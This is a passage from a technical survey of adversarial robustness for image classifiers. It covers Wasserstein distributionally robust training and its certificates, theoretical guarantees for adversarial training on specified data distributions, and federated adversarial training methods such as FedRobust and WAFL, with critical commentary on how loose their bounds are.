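3. Update the network's parameters to reduce the loss at the point this reaches.

With squared distance, one ascent step is

> new x = x + η · ( ∇loss(x) − 2γ(x − x₀) )

where η is the step size. PGD lets x move freely until it leaves the permitted region, whereas here the second term pulls x back more strongly the further it has moved. Inputs whose loss is easy to raise therefore move further than others. Training takes five to ten times as long as ordinary training, about the same as other adversarial training. When γ is high enough, the algorithm provably converges to a stationary point, where the gradient of the average surrogate is zero, at the usual rate for stochastic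 gradient descent. WAFL and FedRobust bring worst-case distributions to federated learning.

The certificate is Theorem 3 of the paper. With probability at least 1 − e⁻ᵗ over the draw of n training examples,

> max over P in the ball around P₀ of E_P[ loss ] ≤ γρ + average of φγ over the training examples + εₙ(t)

For t = 3, this probability is about 95%. The bound holds for all network parameters, all ρ and all γ at once. P₀ is the unknown distribution that produced the training data. The theorem assumes that the loss is bounded but, unlike theorems for specific distributions, assumes nothing about the shape of P₀. The statistical error εₙ(t) shrinks in proportion to 1/√n but grows with the variety of functions that the network can represent.

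The certificate is tightest when ρ equals the average transport cost of the attacks on the training set. The term γρ then cancels the average penalty subtracted inside φγ, leaving the average loss on the attacked training examples plus the statistical error. The bound is still valid at any other ρ, but looser.

### From average loss to errors on individual inputs

Sinha and colleagues concede that the statistical error may be too large for security-critical use. For a given test set they offer a bound without it:

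> average over test inputs of [ max loss within distance √ρ ] ≤ max over P in the ball around the test set of E_P[ loss ] ≤ γρ + average of φγ over the test inputs

The first inequality holds because an attacker who moves every input by at most √ρ stays within the average budget. The second follows from weak duality.

This also gives a bound on the error rate. As Le and colleagues note, the cross-entropy loss is at least ln 2 ≈ 0.69 on any misclassified input, because the correct class then has a probability of at most one half. The loss is never negative, so if B is the right-hand side of the inequality above, then

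> share of test inputs that an attack within √ρ can make the model get wrong ≤ B / ln 2

This share is at most 14.4% if B is 0.1, and the bound gives no information if B is 0.69 or more. The same bound applies to the error rate under every distribution in the ball around the test set.

The surrogate can also certify a single labelled input. If γρ + φγ(z₀) is below ln 2, no change of length up to √ρ can make the model misclassify that input. This guarantee again depends on finding the true maximum in φγ.

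Comparing worst-case losses is a bad way to choose between models, because the model with the lower loss can be less accurate. With ten classes, a model that gives the correct class barely more than a tenth of the probability can be right on every input and still have a loss of almost ln 10 ≈ 2.3. If a model instead gives the correct class just under half of the probability and a wrong class slightly more, it is always wrong, but its loss is only just above ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Le and colleagues proved that such reversals can occur in a Wasserstein ball of any radius. They also found a CIFAR-10 model with higher accuracy and higher loss than another under their distributional attacks. *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* (2022) avoids this problem by applying random changes to each input, as in randomized smoothing, and bounding the fall in accuracy directly.

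### The experiments

Sinha and colleagues first trained tiny networks to separate points near the origin from points further out. Their method produced a round boundary with ELUs, as the symmetry of the problem requires, but a lopsided one with ReLUs.

Sinha and colleagues then trained an ELU network on MNIST. All the methods they compared classified at least 99% of unaltered test images correctly, and theirs made the fewest errors under PGD attacks in both the l2 and l-infinity norms. The plotted certificate lay above the estimated worst-case test loss, as it should, but the plot is not a proof because it leaves out the statistical error term and the penalised loss was strongly concave for only 98% of the training examples. On the rest, gradient ascent may have underestimated the surrogate. They suggest checking concavity approximately from second derivatives at the training points, but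 this check cannot rule out sharper curvature elsewhere.

When they halved γ to train against larger attacks, the concavity condition failed for more than 10% of the examples. Their method then did worse than ordinary adversarial training against large attacks, especially in the l-infinity norm. They acknowledge that it becomes a heuristic in this range. The convergence proof also fails if the cost is the squared l-infinity distance, because that penalty does not add curvature in every direction.

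The method may be more useful for changes in the environment than for image attacks. In a simulation of balancing a pole on a moving cart, an agent trained on perturbed states kept a heavier pole up for 334 steps on average, compared with 150 for an ordinary agent. Both agents did equally well in the original environment. This result is empirical, and there is no certificate for the new physics.

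### Training with a lower price

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues keep the penalty on moving points low enough to allow strong attacks and try to find better maxima. In one of their examples, the loss has two hills, and gradient ascent starts from the points (−1, 1) and (1, −1) and moves each point up the hill on the opposite side. Swapping their destinations would leave the losses unchanged and reduce the total squared distance from about 36.6 to 28.0, so the attack cannot be optimal.

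Their first remedy lets each image in a batch adopt the endpoint of another image's attack if that gives a higher penalised loss. Their second trains a separate network to generate the attacks, with an architecture that rules out wasteful crossings. On CIFAR-10, with an l2 budget of 0.5 per image at test time, the methods compare as follows:

| Training method | Unaltered | AutoAttack | Run time |
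|---|---|---|---|
| Sinha's ascent at a low price | 90.08% | 48.86% | 1,320 s |
| PGD | 90.05% | 50.26% | 659 s |
| Shared endpoints | 91.39% | 54.47% | 3,612 s |
| Attack network | 91.41% | 57.71% | 4,037 s |

Without the better search, the distributional method was slightly less robust than PGD training and took twice as long. The new methods are more robust but do not restore the certificate, because an imperfect attack gives only a lower bound on the surrogate. Sharing endpoints has been proven to find the maximum as the batch size goes to infinity, but not for batches of practical size.

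### Certificates without a smooth network

*Certified Distributional Robustness on Smoothed Classifiers* (Yang, Xiang and colleagues, 2020) makes the loss smooth by adding Gaussian noise to the input. If the original loss lies between 0 and M, its average over noise of standard deviation σ is smooth with L = 2M/σ², even for a ReLU network. The rest of the argument then holds, and training alternates between perturbing inputs to raise the noisy loss and updating the network to lower it.

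The experiments fall far outside the lemma's guarantee. The lemma requires a penalty coefficient above L/2 = M/σ², which is 100 for σ = 0.1 and M = 1, but the experiments used values between 0.25 and 5. The true loss may be smoother than the lemma assumes, so the inner problem could still be concave, but the lemma does not prove it.

Another problem is that Yang and colleagues measure the attacker's distance after adding the noise, so the defender's noise uses up the attacker's budget. On a CIFAR-10 image, noise with σ = 0.1 has an average squared length of about 31, while the largest attack budget in their CIFAR-10 experiments was 1.53² ≈ 2.3. We can therefore conclude little from the theorem about the attacks they tested.

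On CIFAR-10, their model kept 66.93% accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack with an l2 radius of 0.92, compared with 48.71% for SmoothAdv. Part of this lead may come from weak baselines, since plain PGD training scored only 0.88%. The PGD result may also overstate the model's robustness, as with Cohen's smoothed models.

*Concave Certificates* (Chu, 2026) gives a bound that requires no smoothness. It finds the most the loss can rise at any training point when that point moves a given distance, then draws the lowest concave curve above this function. Suppose the loss jumps from 0 to 1 once a point has moved by 0.5, a squared distance of 0.25. The concave curve rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 as the squared distance goes from 0 to 0.25, so if the average squared distance is limited to ρ = 0.01, the average loss can rise by at most 0.04. An attacker achieves this by moving 4% of the points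 by 0.5. No bound based on gradients or Lipschitz constants could handle this jump. For a deep network, however, the worst rise at each distance is hard to compute, so Chu replaces it with a looser quantity calculated layer by layer.

### Robust overfitting

Adversarially trained networks often become less robust on test images late in training, even as they keep improving on the training set. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, found that training over a Wasserstein ball has the same problem. They attribute it to the difference between the training sample and the true distribution, and give the adversary a second budget to cover this difference. After moving the images within the Wasserstein budget, the adversary can reweight them, as long as the KL divergence between the distributions before and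 after reweighting is at most s.

In practice, the algorithm attacks each batch and then gives the images with the highest losses more weight. The accompanying theorem concerns the exact worst case, which the algorithm only approximates. For any extra radius τ > 0, the expected loss on test inputs under per-input attacks of size ε is at most the training objective with Wasserstein budget ε + τ, with probability at least

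> 1 − e^(−sn) · (4/δ)^m

For the version of the distance used in the experiments, δ is τ divided by one plus the diameter of the data space. The number of balls of radius δ needed to cover that space is m. The bound does not require the loss to be smooth or depend on the size of the network.

For real images, the probability is almost certainly meaningless. With CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, the default s = 0.1 and τ = 8/255 in the l-infinity norm, δ is about 0.016, and m has to be below about 900. That means about 900 balls of radius 4/255 would have to cover every possible image. Liu and colleagues reply that images have far fewer effective dimensions than pixels, about 26 for CIFAR-10. But covering even a 26-dimensional unit cube takes about 10³⁹ such balls.

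The method reduces overfitting in practice. The table gives averages over three runs of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. UDR is an earlier Wasserstein method without the second budget. The "best" and "last" columns show accuracy under ten-step PGD at the best and last epochs, and the AutoAttack figures appear to come from the last epoch.

| Training method | Unaltered | Best | Last | AutoAttack |
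|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 84.80% | 52.91% | 45.16% | 41.62% |
| UDR | 83.87% | 53.23% | 46.60% | 42.81% |
| Liu and colleagues | 83.34% | 51.95% | 48.58% | 44.06% |

The new method loses 3.36 points after its peak, compared with 7.75 for PGD training. But PGD training has the higher peak, so stopping it at the right epoch would give better robust accuracy under this attack than running either method to the end. The same was true on CIFAR-100 and with a larger network on CIFAR-10. The "best" figures are slightly inflated because Liu and colleagues used the test images to pick the best epoch.

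## Proofs that adversarial training works on specified data distributions

To prove in advance that adversarial training will produce a robust network, researchers usually have to assume a particular data distribution and a simple model. The earlier sections contain no such proof. Certificates check a network after training, and the bound over a Wasserstein ball holds whether the resulting loss is high or low.

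### How many examples robustness needs

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, studied two classes of points in d dimensions. A point with label y = +1 or −1 has the form

> x = y · θ + σ · (standard Gaussian noise)

where θ is an unknown vector of length √d, so its coordinates have a typical size of 1. The noise level is σ = c · d^(1/4) for a small constant c, and the attacker may change every coordinate by up to ε.

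A single labelled example (x, y) is enough for 99% ordinary accuracy. The learner uses w = yx as the weights of a linear classifier. On a new point, the score for the correct class averages about d, with random variation of about σ²√d = c²d, so it rarely has the wrong sign.

This classifier is easy to attack. As in the earlier linear example, an l-infinity attack lowers the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Each weight is mostly noise of size σ, so the drop is roughly εσd = cε · d^(5/4), which exceeds d in high dimensions even for a small ε. Averaging n examples divides the noise in each weight by √n, and the classifier becomes robust once n is on the order of ε²√d.

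Schmidt and colleagues proved that no other algorithm can do much better. Any classifier trained on fewer than about ε²√d / log d examples has an expected robust error close to one half, which is no better than always giving the same answer. In the proof, θ is random. Given the training data, the learner's best estimate of θ is some vector z, and new points of the two classes are centred on z and −z. With so few examples, every coordinate of z is probably smaller than ε. The attacker can then subtract z from the positive points and add it to the negative ones, which gives both classes the same distribution.

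A robust classifier exists here but is difficult to find. Using θ itself as the weights works, because an attack then lowers the average score by at most a fraction of about ε. The factor √d is about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image and 388 for a full-size ImageNet photograph, but the theorem leaves its constants unspecified, so these figures can't be used to calculate how much larger a real training set must be. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (2019) shows that the extra examples don't need labels, since one labelled example and sufficiently many unlabelled ones are enough to learn a robust classifier in the same model.

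The need for more data depends on the distribution. In a second model, every coordinate is +1 or −1 and matches the class pattern slightly more often than not. Rounding each coordinate to +1 or −1 undoes any change smaller than 1, so one training example is again enough, even to learn a robust classifier. MNIST images are nearly black and white, and adding a similar thresholding layer greatly reduced the number of training images a network needed to become robust. The layer made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

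Adversarial training may reduce ordinary accuracy even with unlimited data. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves that if the noise is stronger in some of the informative directions than in others, adversarial training gives a strictly higher ordinary error than the best possible classifier. The robust classifier spreads its weight more evenly across these directions than the most accurate classifier, which relies heavily on the low-noise ones.

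### Halfspaces with noisy labels

The learner in Schmidt's proof only averages examples. *Provable Robustness of Adversarial Training for Learning Halfspaces with Noise* (Zou, Frei and Gu, 2021) proved a guarantee for adversarial training itself, for linear classifiers (halfspaces). Because the classifier's score is linear, each training step can use the exact worst-case perturbation.

Earlier proofs required a linear boundary that separates the classes with a clear margin, but Zou and colleagues allow any pattern of wrong labels. Their proof requires that the inputs, when projected onto any plane, be neither too concentrated nor too sparse near the origin. The standard Gaussian meets this condition, as do other log-concave distributions (a family of single-peaked distributions) with equal variance in all directions.

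Let OPT be the lowest robust error that any halfspace can achieve at the given radius. Up to constants and logarithms, adversarial training finds a halfspace with at most the following robust error:

| Training loss | l2 attacks | l-infinity attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy and similar losses | √OPT | d^(1/4) · √OPT + √d · OPT |
| Sigmoid-shaped loss | OPT | d^(1/4) · OPT |

The sigmoid-shaped loss levels off for badly misclassified points, which limits the influence of wrong labels.

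With OPT = 1% and the 3,072 dimensions of CIFAR-10, the cross-entropy bound is about 10% for l2 attacks. For l-infinity attacks it is about 130%, which guarantees nothing because error cannot exceed 100%. The sigmoid-shaped loss lowers the l-infinity bound to about 7%, but that theorem requires a radius of order d^(−3/4), or about 1/400. It also requires the best robust halfspace to have an ordinary error of order one in a million. All these figures leave out the unknown constants.

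*Efficiently Learning Adversarially Robust Halfspaces with Noise* (2020) gives an efficient algorithm for the case where labels are wrong purely at random. It works for any of the usual norms, without any assumption about the distribution of inputs.

Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan (2026), in *Geometrically Constrained Learning I*, went beyond halfspaces. Their guarantee competes with every classifier whose boundary lies within l2 distance r of a random Gaussian point with probability at most Kr, for all r. They replace the attack in adversarial training with a constraint. Their algorithm fits a polynomial Q(x, a), where Q(x, 0) is the prediction at x and the extra coordinate a stands for distance. The constraint is

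> length of the gradient of Q in x ≤ rate at which Q rises with a

Moving x by a distance r then raises Q(x, a) by no more than raising a by r would. Q(x, r) is therefore an upper limit on the prediction anywhere within r of x, and Q(x, −r) is a lower limit. The algorithm enforces the constraint only on average, so it smooths the polynomial to fix the points that violate it. The final classifier's robust error exceeds the lowest ordinary error in the class by at most a constant times Kr.

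The running time is at least of order d^(K²/ε²), where ε is now the permitted excess error. With K = 1, ε = 0.1 and CIFAR-10's dimensions, that is about 10³⁴⁹ steps, ignoring constants and logarithms. The algorithm is efficient in theory because its running time is polynomial in d for fixed K and ε, but it is too slow to run on images.

### Very wide networks

The first convergence proofs for neural networks covered extremely wide networks. During training, each weight in these networks moves only slightly from its random starting value. The network therefore behaves almost like a linear function of its weights, which makes gradient descent much easier to analyse.

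The first step was *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks* (2019). In *Over-parameterized Adversarial Training* (2020), Zhang, Plevrakis and colleagues proved that adversarial training reaches a low robust loss on the training examples. For ReLU networks, they reduced the required width and running time from exponential to polynomial.

As Zou and colleagues note, neither proof bounds the robust error on new examples, which can be much higher than on training examples. Schmidt and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network that correctly classified almost all attacked training images but only 47% of attacked test images. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (Lee and Chung, 2026) also cites later work showing that theories of networks whose weights barely move cannot explain robustness. Real networks learn new features during training, and researchers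 have tried to account for this in recent proofs.

### Robust and non-robust features

In *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, Li and Li (2024) model an image as a set of patches. A few patches contain a strong feature of the class, such as a cat's ears. Most contain only a weak one, such as the texture of its fur, and all patches have Gaussian noise. The attacker's l-infinity budget is large enough to replace a weak feature with another class's weak feature but too small to erase a strong one.

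In the simulation, each image has one strong patch of strength 2 and 15 weak patches of strength 1, and the attacker's budget is 1.2. Early in training, how fast the network learns a feature depends on the sum of its patches' cubed strengths, which is 2³ = 8 for the strong feature and 15 × 1³ = 15 for the weak one. Under ordinary training, the network therefore learns the weak feature first. Once it fits the training data, the gradients vanish and the strong feature remains almost unlearned. An attacker can then change the network's answer by replacing the weak features.

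Adversarial training starts the same way. As the network comes to rely on the weak feature, the training attack begins to erase it, and the network stops learning it. The strong feature keeps a strength of at least 2 − 1.2 = 0.8, so the network continues to learn it. In the simulation, robust accuracy stayed at zero until about the 150th pass through the data and then began to rise.

Li and Li proved that, for a two-layer convolutional network with a smoothed ReLU, the robust test error approaches 100% after ordinary training and zero after adversarial training as d grows. Although the adversarial training uses an attack with a single gradient step, its guarantee covers every perturbation within the budget.

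They also tested the idea on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. For each dataset, they built two versions of the images, one from the features of an ordinary network and one from the features of an adversarially trained network. Networks trained adversarially learned more from the second version than ordinarily trained networks did. This is weak support, because they defined robust features as those that an adversarially trained network uses.

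*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) uses another synthetic model to show that adversarial training can also discard useful features. The trained classifier gives zero weight to features that several classes share when the perturbation radius is above a certain threshold.

Lee and Chung found that a few difficult examples can reverse Li and Li's positive result. In their model, most training images contain a robust feature that a two-layer network can learn, and a few contain a robust feature that the network cannot represent. Adversarial training brings the robust test error close to zero without these difficult images, but a small number of them, at most proportional to log d, keeps the error near one half, even on test images that contain only the learnable feature. The network learns that feature, then continues training on the images it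 still misclassifies and memorises their noise, which an attacker can exploit on new images.

In the proof, the training attack can change only the patch with the feature, whereas the test attack can change every patch. The model is therefore never trained against changes to the patches where the failure occurs, and training with ordinary PGD might do better.

Experiments on real data provide some evidence for this mechanism. Lee and Chung trained 60 ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with several robust methods, and every network misclassified the same 5,217 of the 50,000 training images. For a much larger architecture, the number was 1,559. Putting more of these images into the training set made robust overfitting worse. But real networks do not fail as badly as the theorem predicts. The PGD-trained network in the previous section lost about eight percentage points of robust accuracy after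 its peak and did not fall to chance.

The theory also led to a rule for distillation on attacked images, which is to choose a robust teacher that is uncertain about the difficult images. Such a teacher does not push the student to memorise them. Across five distillation methods, students of a confident teacher lost an average of 7.23 points of robust accuracy after their peak, while students of an uncertain teacher lost 0.53.

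### Learning without assumptions about the distribution

Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, proved that a learner can robustly learn any set of classifiers with finite VC dimension, from any distribution and against any perturbation set, but sometimes only if it may output a classifier from outside the set. The VC dimension measures the richness of a set as the largest number of inputs that its classifiers can label in every possible way. Ordinary learning is possible exactly when this number is finite.

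For any number of training examples, they constructed a set of classifiers with VC dimension at most 1. The classifiers have isolated flaws near some of the inputs, and no two share a flaw. A learner that has to choose one classifier from the set can check for flaws near the training examples but not near inputs it has never seen. A majority vote of three classifiers would have no flaws, but it does not belong to the set. Choosing the classifier with the lowest robust training error, as adversarial training tries to do, can therefore fail however much data there is.

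The 2019 bound on the number of examples could grow exponentially with the VC dimension. *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (Hanneke and Shaeiri, 2026) reduced it to the same order as for ordinary learning. Its learner trains a robust classifier on each subset of the examples and takes a majority vote. Montasser independently proved the same rate for data on which some classifier in the set makes no robust errors.

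This is consistent with Schmidt's result because Hanneke and Shaeiri compare the worst distribution for robust learning with the worst for ordinary learning. For linear classifiers in d dimensions, ordinary learning already needs a number of examples proportional to d in the worst case. Schmidt's Gaussian mixture is unusually easy for ordinary learning, so requiring robustness there noticeably increases the number of examples needed.

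The bound is too loose to be useful for practical neural networks. In the error-free case, the expected robust error is at most 60 times the VC dimension divided by the number of examples. With 50,000 examples, this is below 100% only if the VC dimension is at most 833, and even a linear classifier on CIFAR-10 pixels exceeds that. The constant could probably be reduced, but neural networks usually have a far larger VC dimension. The theorem also assumes that training finds the true worst-case perturbations, whereas PGD only approximates them.

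### Data concentrated in small regions

All these results assume that a reasonably robust classifier exists, but some earlier theorems suggest that none does. For example, if a class is spread out enough on a high-dimensional sphere, nearly all its points lie close to a point the classifier misclassifies.

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, showed that this conclusion need not hold when the data are concentrated in a tiny part of the space. They first proved that such concentration is necessary. If a classifier resists l2 changes of size ε on most inputs, most of some class must lie at least ε inside the region that the classifier assigns to it. In high dimensions, that interior contains almost none of the region's volume. For instance, shrinking the radius of a 3,072-dimensional ball by 1% leaves about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ of its volume.

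Concentration alone doesn't guarantee that a robust classifier exists, because two classes could occupy the same small region. Pal and colleagues proved that one exists if each class also puts little probability within 2ε of the regions where the others concentrate. The classifier in their proof assigns each region and its surroundings to one class. They did not show that adversarial training or any other practical method would find this classifier in general. For data near a few low-dimensional planes, they constructed a robust classifier whose certificates cover some input changes that those from randomized smoothing do not.

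### Which assumptions real data meet

Natural images probably meet the conditions for a robust classifier to exist, at least for small changes. Li and Li cite a finding by Yang and colleagues that typical attack budgets are much smaller than the distance between images of different classes. Pal and colleagues argue that such a classifier should exist because human vision copes well with small changes. The diffusion-based classifier described earlier provides more direct evidence. It certifies 65.5% of CIFAR-10 images at an l2 radius of 0.5, so by Pal's theorem at least one class must have about that share of its images in a very small part of the region assigned to it.

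The assumptions about training are harder to defend. A log-concave distribution has a single peak, while a collection of photographs probably has many clusters. The patch model is more realistic because objects have a few distinctive parts and a lot of texture, but real features are not mutually perpendicular vectors that each fit inside one patch.

These models fit text less well because words are discrete, so an attacker cannot shift them by a small amount. None of these papers tests its assumptions on text. The results of Montasser and colleagues and of Hanneke and Shaeiri cover word substitutions, since they allow any perturbation set, but their bounds are no more informative for word substitutions than for other perturbations.

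The theorems would not give a robust accuracy for a deployed model even if its data met every assumption. Most leave constants unspecified or hold only as the dimension grows. Several compare the trained model with the best possible classifier, whose robust error is unknown. The results that bound test error after adversarial training apply to linear or two-layer models. Lange and colleagues consider robust training of large modern systems far out of reach, and the theory needed to guarantee it even further away.

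## Federated adversarial training with honest clients

In federated adversarial training, each client attacks its own inputs before every update, and the server averages the resulting weights as usual. Ten-step PGD takes a lot of computation for a small device, so *SAFE* (2026), a system for brain-computer interfaces, uses a single-step gradient attack.

If every client follows this procedure honestly and attacks begin only once the model is in use, the finished model can have certificates for individual inputs, or the training can aim to limit the average loss over a set of possible data distributions.

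### Certificates for the averaged model

A certificate depends only on the final weights, so the proof needs no federated version. Anyone who has the weights can run a verifier or apply randomized smoothing. Federated training can still change how many inputs receive a certificate, because averaging the weights of networks that each work well can produce a worse network.

Suppose two clients each train a network with one input x and two hidden units. Client A's network has weights of 1 for the first unit and 0 for the second, and client B's has the reverse, so both compute ReLU(x). Both classify an input as positive when the output is above 0.6, so they classify x = 1 as positive with a certified radius of 0.4. Averaging the networks sets every weight to 0.5. Each unit then contributes 0.5 × ReLU(0.5x), so the shared network outputs 0.5 at x = 1 and classifies it as negative. In practice,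 clients start each round from the same weights, which makes such a mismatch less likely, but long local training on different data can still make their weights diverge.

In *Certifiably-Robust Federated Adversarial Learning via Randomized Smoothing*, Chen, Goldhahn and colleagues (2021) tested how much federated averaging reduces certified accuracy. In their method, Fed-SmoothAdv, a random sample of clients run SmoothAdv on their own images in each round of federated averaging. After the last round, the researchers certify the shared model using Cohen's theorem.

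Chen and colleagues trained AlexNet, an older convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 simulated devices. Each device held 500 images, and 100 devices took part in each of the 150 rounds. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so each image must have been on about ten devices on average. The certified accuracy curves were slightly below those of central SmoothAdv, which used the same number of images per round.

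Uneven data made almost no difference, but the split was only mildly uneven. In the "heterogeneous" setting, half of each device's images came from one class and the rest were spread over the other nine. Each device had about 250 images of its main class and 28 of each of the others, while a real client may have no images of some classes. *FedAPT* (2025), which adversarially tunes the prompts of a vision-language model across clients, tested far more uneven splits, with as few as five of ImageNet's 1,000 classes per client. Its accuracy under a 100-step PGD attack improved significantly as clients received more classes.

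Chen and colleagues also made the attack cheaper to compute. Backpropagation through the network is slow, so they estimated the gradient of the smoothed probability from the network's outputs alone:

> gradient ≈ average over noise of (noise / σ²) · F(x + noise)_y

Noise directions that raise the probability of the correct class y get more weight, so the average points toward higher probability of y, and the attacker moves the opposite way. Estimating the direction this way made training two to three times faster with no noticeable loss of certified accuracy. However, the average used only two noise samples in 3,072 dimensions, so its direction was almost random. If an attack this poor works as well as one with real gradients, the attack may have contributed little, and most of the benefit may have come from training on noisy images. The ablation study can't test this explanation because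 it has no model trained on noise without an attack.

### When federation helps a client

Alfarra and colleagues compared federated training with each client training alone. They altered the training images with random rotations, shifts or pixel noise, and used no adversarial attack. They split CIFAR-10 at random among 4, 10 or 20 clients, trained a ResNet-18 and certified 500 test images per client with randomized smoothing.

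With four clients, each had 12,500 training images, which could be enough to train a robust model without federation. With 10 or 20 clients, federation improved certified robustness to rotation by more than 20% and reduced the gap between the best and worst clients.

Each client can then personalise the shared model by training it a little longer on local data. This made little difference if the federated training had already used random rotations. But if it had aimed only for accuracy, a short personalisation phase with the right alterations greatly improved certified accuracy against pixel noise, rotation and translation. Clients don't have to agree on a threat in advance, so one can personalise against rotation and another against pixel noise. At low noise levels, personalising the shared model worked better than robust training on local data alone and took much less computation. At higher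 levels, the two methods did about equally well, at least with ten clients.

Alfarra and colleagues also trained personal models throughout, with a penalty for moving away from the average of all clients' weights. Models that moved further from the average were less robust.

The split was random, so all clients had data from the same distribution. Alfarra and colleagues point out that this is the best case for training alone, but it is also an easy case for averaging. Their results show the value of more data but provide little evidence about clients whose data differ.

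### Agnostic federated learning

An average over all clients can hide poor results for one of them. Suppose a large hospital supplies 90% of the data and a small one 10%. One model has a loss of 0.2 at the large hospital and 0.8 at the small one, and another has 0.4 at both. Federated averaging minimizes the average loss weighted by data, which is lower for the first model (0.26 against 0.4). But the second model is much better if most of the patients it later serves are like those of the small hospital.

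Agnostic federated learning, which Mohri, Sivek and Suresh introduced in 2019, minimises the loss on the worst mixture of the clients' distributions:

> min over θ of max over weights λ of Σᵢ λᵢ · (loss on client i)

The weights λᵢ are non-negative and add up to one. An attacker who can choose any such weights does the most damage by putting all the weight on the client with the highest loss, because a weighted average can't exceed its largest term. The method would therefore choose the second model, whose loss is at most 0.4 on any mixture of the two hospitals' data.

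This bound covers changes in where the inputs come from, not changes to the inputs themselves, so it offers no protection against adversarial examples. It also applies only to the training data, and a client with few examples may have a much higher loss on new ones. *FedeRage* (2026) works on proving that agnostic training converges when clients' models drift apart between averaging steps.

### One shift per device

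FedRobust lets the attacker change the inputs, but in the same way for every image on a device. Reisizadeh, Farnia and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Federated Learning*, had cameras in mind, since each camera has its own contrast, brightness and blur. They assume that device i sees images from a common distribution after an affine change:

> x → Λᵢx + δᵢ

Λᵢ is a matrix and δᵢ a fixed shift. Training looks for the change that does the most damage on each device, minus a penalty for its size:

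> min over θ of the average over devices of max over Λᵢ, δᵢ of [ loss on device i − λ‖Λᵢ − I‖² − λ‖δᵢ‖² ]

Here λ sets the penalty for changing the images, I is the identity matrix, and ‖Λᵢ − I‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of Λᵢ − I. Because solving the inner problem fully at every step would be slow, each device takes one gradient step that raises this objective by changing Λᵢ and δᵢ, and one that lowers the loss by changing the weights. After τ such pairs of steps, the server averages the weights, while Λᵢ and δᵢ stay on the device.

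The convergence proof uses the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition. A function g satisfies it if, for some μ > 0,

> ‖gradient of g‖² ≥ 2μ · ( g − lowest value of g )

The gradient can then be zero only at the lowest value, so descent can't get stuck elsewhere, even if g is not convex. If the objective satisfies this condition in the weights and its negative satisfies it in the attack variables, the gap to the best solution shrinks exponentially until it reaches a floor. Part of the floor is proportional to (τ − 1)² times a measure of how much the clients' gradients differ, so going from 2 local steps to 11 multiplies that part by 100. Larger permitted attacks also raise the floor. If only the condition on the attack holds, Reisizadeh and colleagues prove just that training approaches a stationary point. For a deep network, that condition is hard to check unless the penalty is high enough to make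 the attacker's problem concave.

Even an exact solution would not certify distributional robustness. Reisizadeh and colleagues show that the penalty is an upper bound on the Wasserstein cost of the same affine change. For a pure shift δ, the Wasserstein cost in their theorem is half the squared length of δ, while the bound is at least the full squared length. A penalty larger than the Wasserstein cost makes the inner maximum too low, so the training objective is only a lower bound on the distributionally robust loss. That robust loss also allows only affine changes, far fewer than a Wasserstein ball contains.

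In the CIFAR-10 tests, ten devices held 5,000 images each. Under worst-case affine shifts, FedRobust was up to 54% more accurate than federated averaging and usually more accurate than PGD training. It trained four times as fast as PGD training and nearly always matched it against ordinary l2 attacks, which FedRobust was not designed to resist.

This may be because these affine attacks resemble adversarial perturbations more than camera faults. Raising the contrast of a CIFAR-10 image by 10% gives ‖Λ − I‖ = 0.1 × √3,072 ≈ 5.5. One test limited this quantity to 0.4, which allows a contrast change of only 0.7%. An attacker can do much more damage within the same limit by moving all the images in the single direction that most reduces the network's accuracy.

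### A Wasserstein ball around all the clients

Sinha's method, which applies a penalty γ for moving inputs, also works across clients. *Learning while Respecting Privacy and Robustness to Distributional Uncertainties and Adversarial Data* (Sadeghi, Wang and colleagues, 2020) develops a federated version that learns γ along with the network's weights. It still has to keep γ above a minimum so that the attacker's problem has a single maximum.

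Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2022), in *On the Generalization of Wasserstein Robust Federated Learning*, fix γ in advance. Their method, WAFL, covers every distribution in a Wasserstein ball around a weighted mixture of the clients' data. No client can see the mixture, but Wasserstein duality turns the worst case over the ball into an average over individual training points. This average splits into one part per client:

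> Σᵢ λᵢ · ( average of φγ over client i's data )

Each client can therefore run Sinha's algorithm on its own data between averaging steps.

Nguyen and colleagues prove that training converges if the loss is convex in the weights and every client takes part in every round. Neither condition held in their CIFAR-10 tests, which used a convolutional network and sampled 10 of 20 clients per round.

Their generalisation theorem bounds the excess loss, which is how much worse the trained model does than the best model of its kind. With probability at least 1 − p, the excess loss on every distribution Q in the ball is at most

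> Σᵢ λᵢ · [ 48C/√nᵢ + 2M · √( 2 ln(2m/p) / nᵢ ) ] + training error + 2Lρ + |γ − γ*| · ρ²

There are m clients, and client i has nᵢ examples. M is the largest possible loss, C measures the richness of the set of models, L is the fastest rate at which the loss can change with the input, ρ is the radius of the ball, and γ* is the optimal penalty for that radius. More data shrinks the first two terms but not 2Lρ, so the theorem allows a model trained for a large ball to be much worse than the best one.

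The bound is too loose for practical use. With 20 clients, 2,500 examples each, M = 1 and p = 5%, the second term alone is about 0.15. For a logistic regression on MNIST with 600 images per client, the first term is up to 260 × L′ × B, where L′ is the fastest rate at which the loss can change with the weights and B is the largest permitted length of the weight vector. The theorem limits only the excess loss, so the total loss could still be high if no model of that kind did well on Q.

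Nguyen and colleagues tested WAFL by attacking the test images of 20% to 80% of the clients with PGD, using ten steps at 8/255 on CIFAR-10. WAFL had the highest accuracy of the methods they compared, with nearly 45% on CIFAR-10 and over 50% on MNIST when 80% of clients were attacked. These figures include the unattacked clients. If WAFL classified 70% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, for example, an overall accuracy of 45% would mean about 39% on the attacked clients. A stronger attack, such as AutoAttack, might lower that accuracy further.

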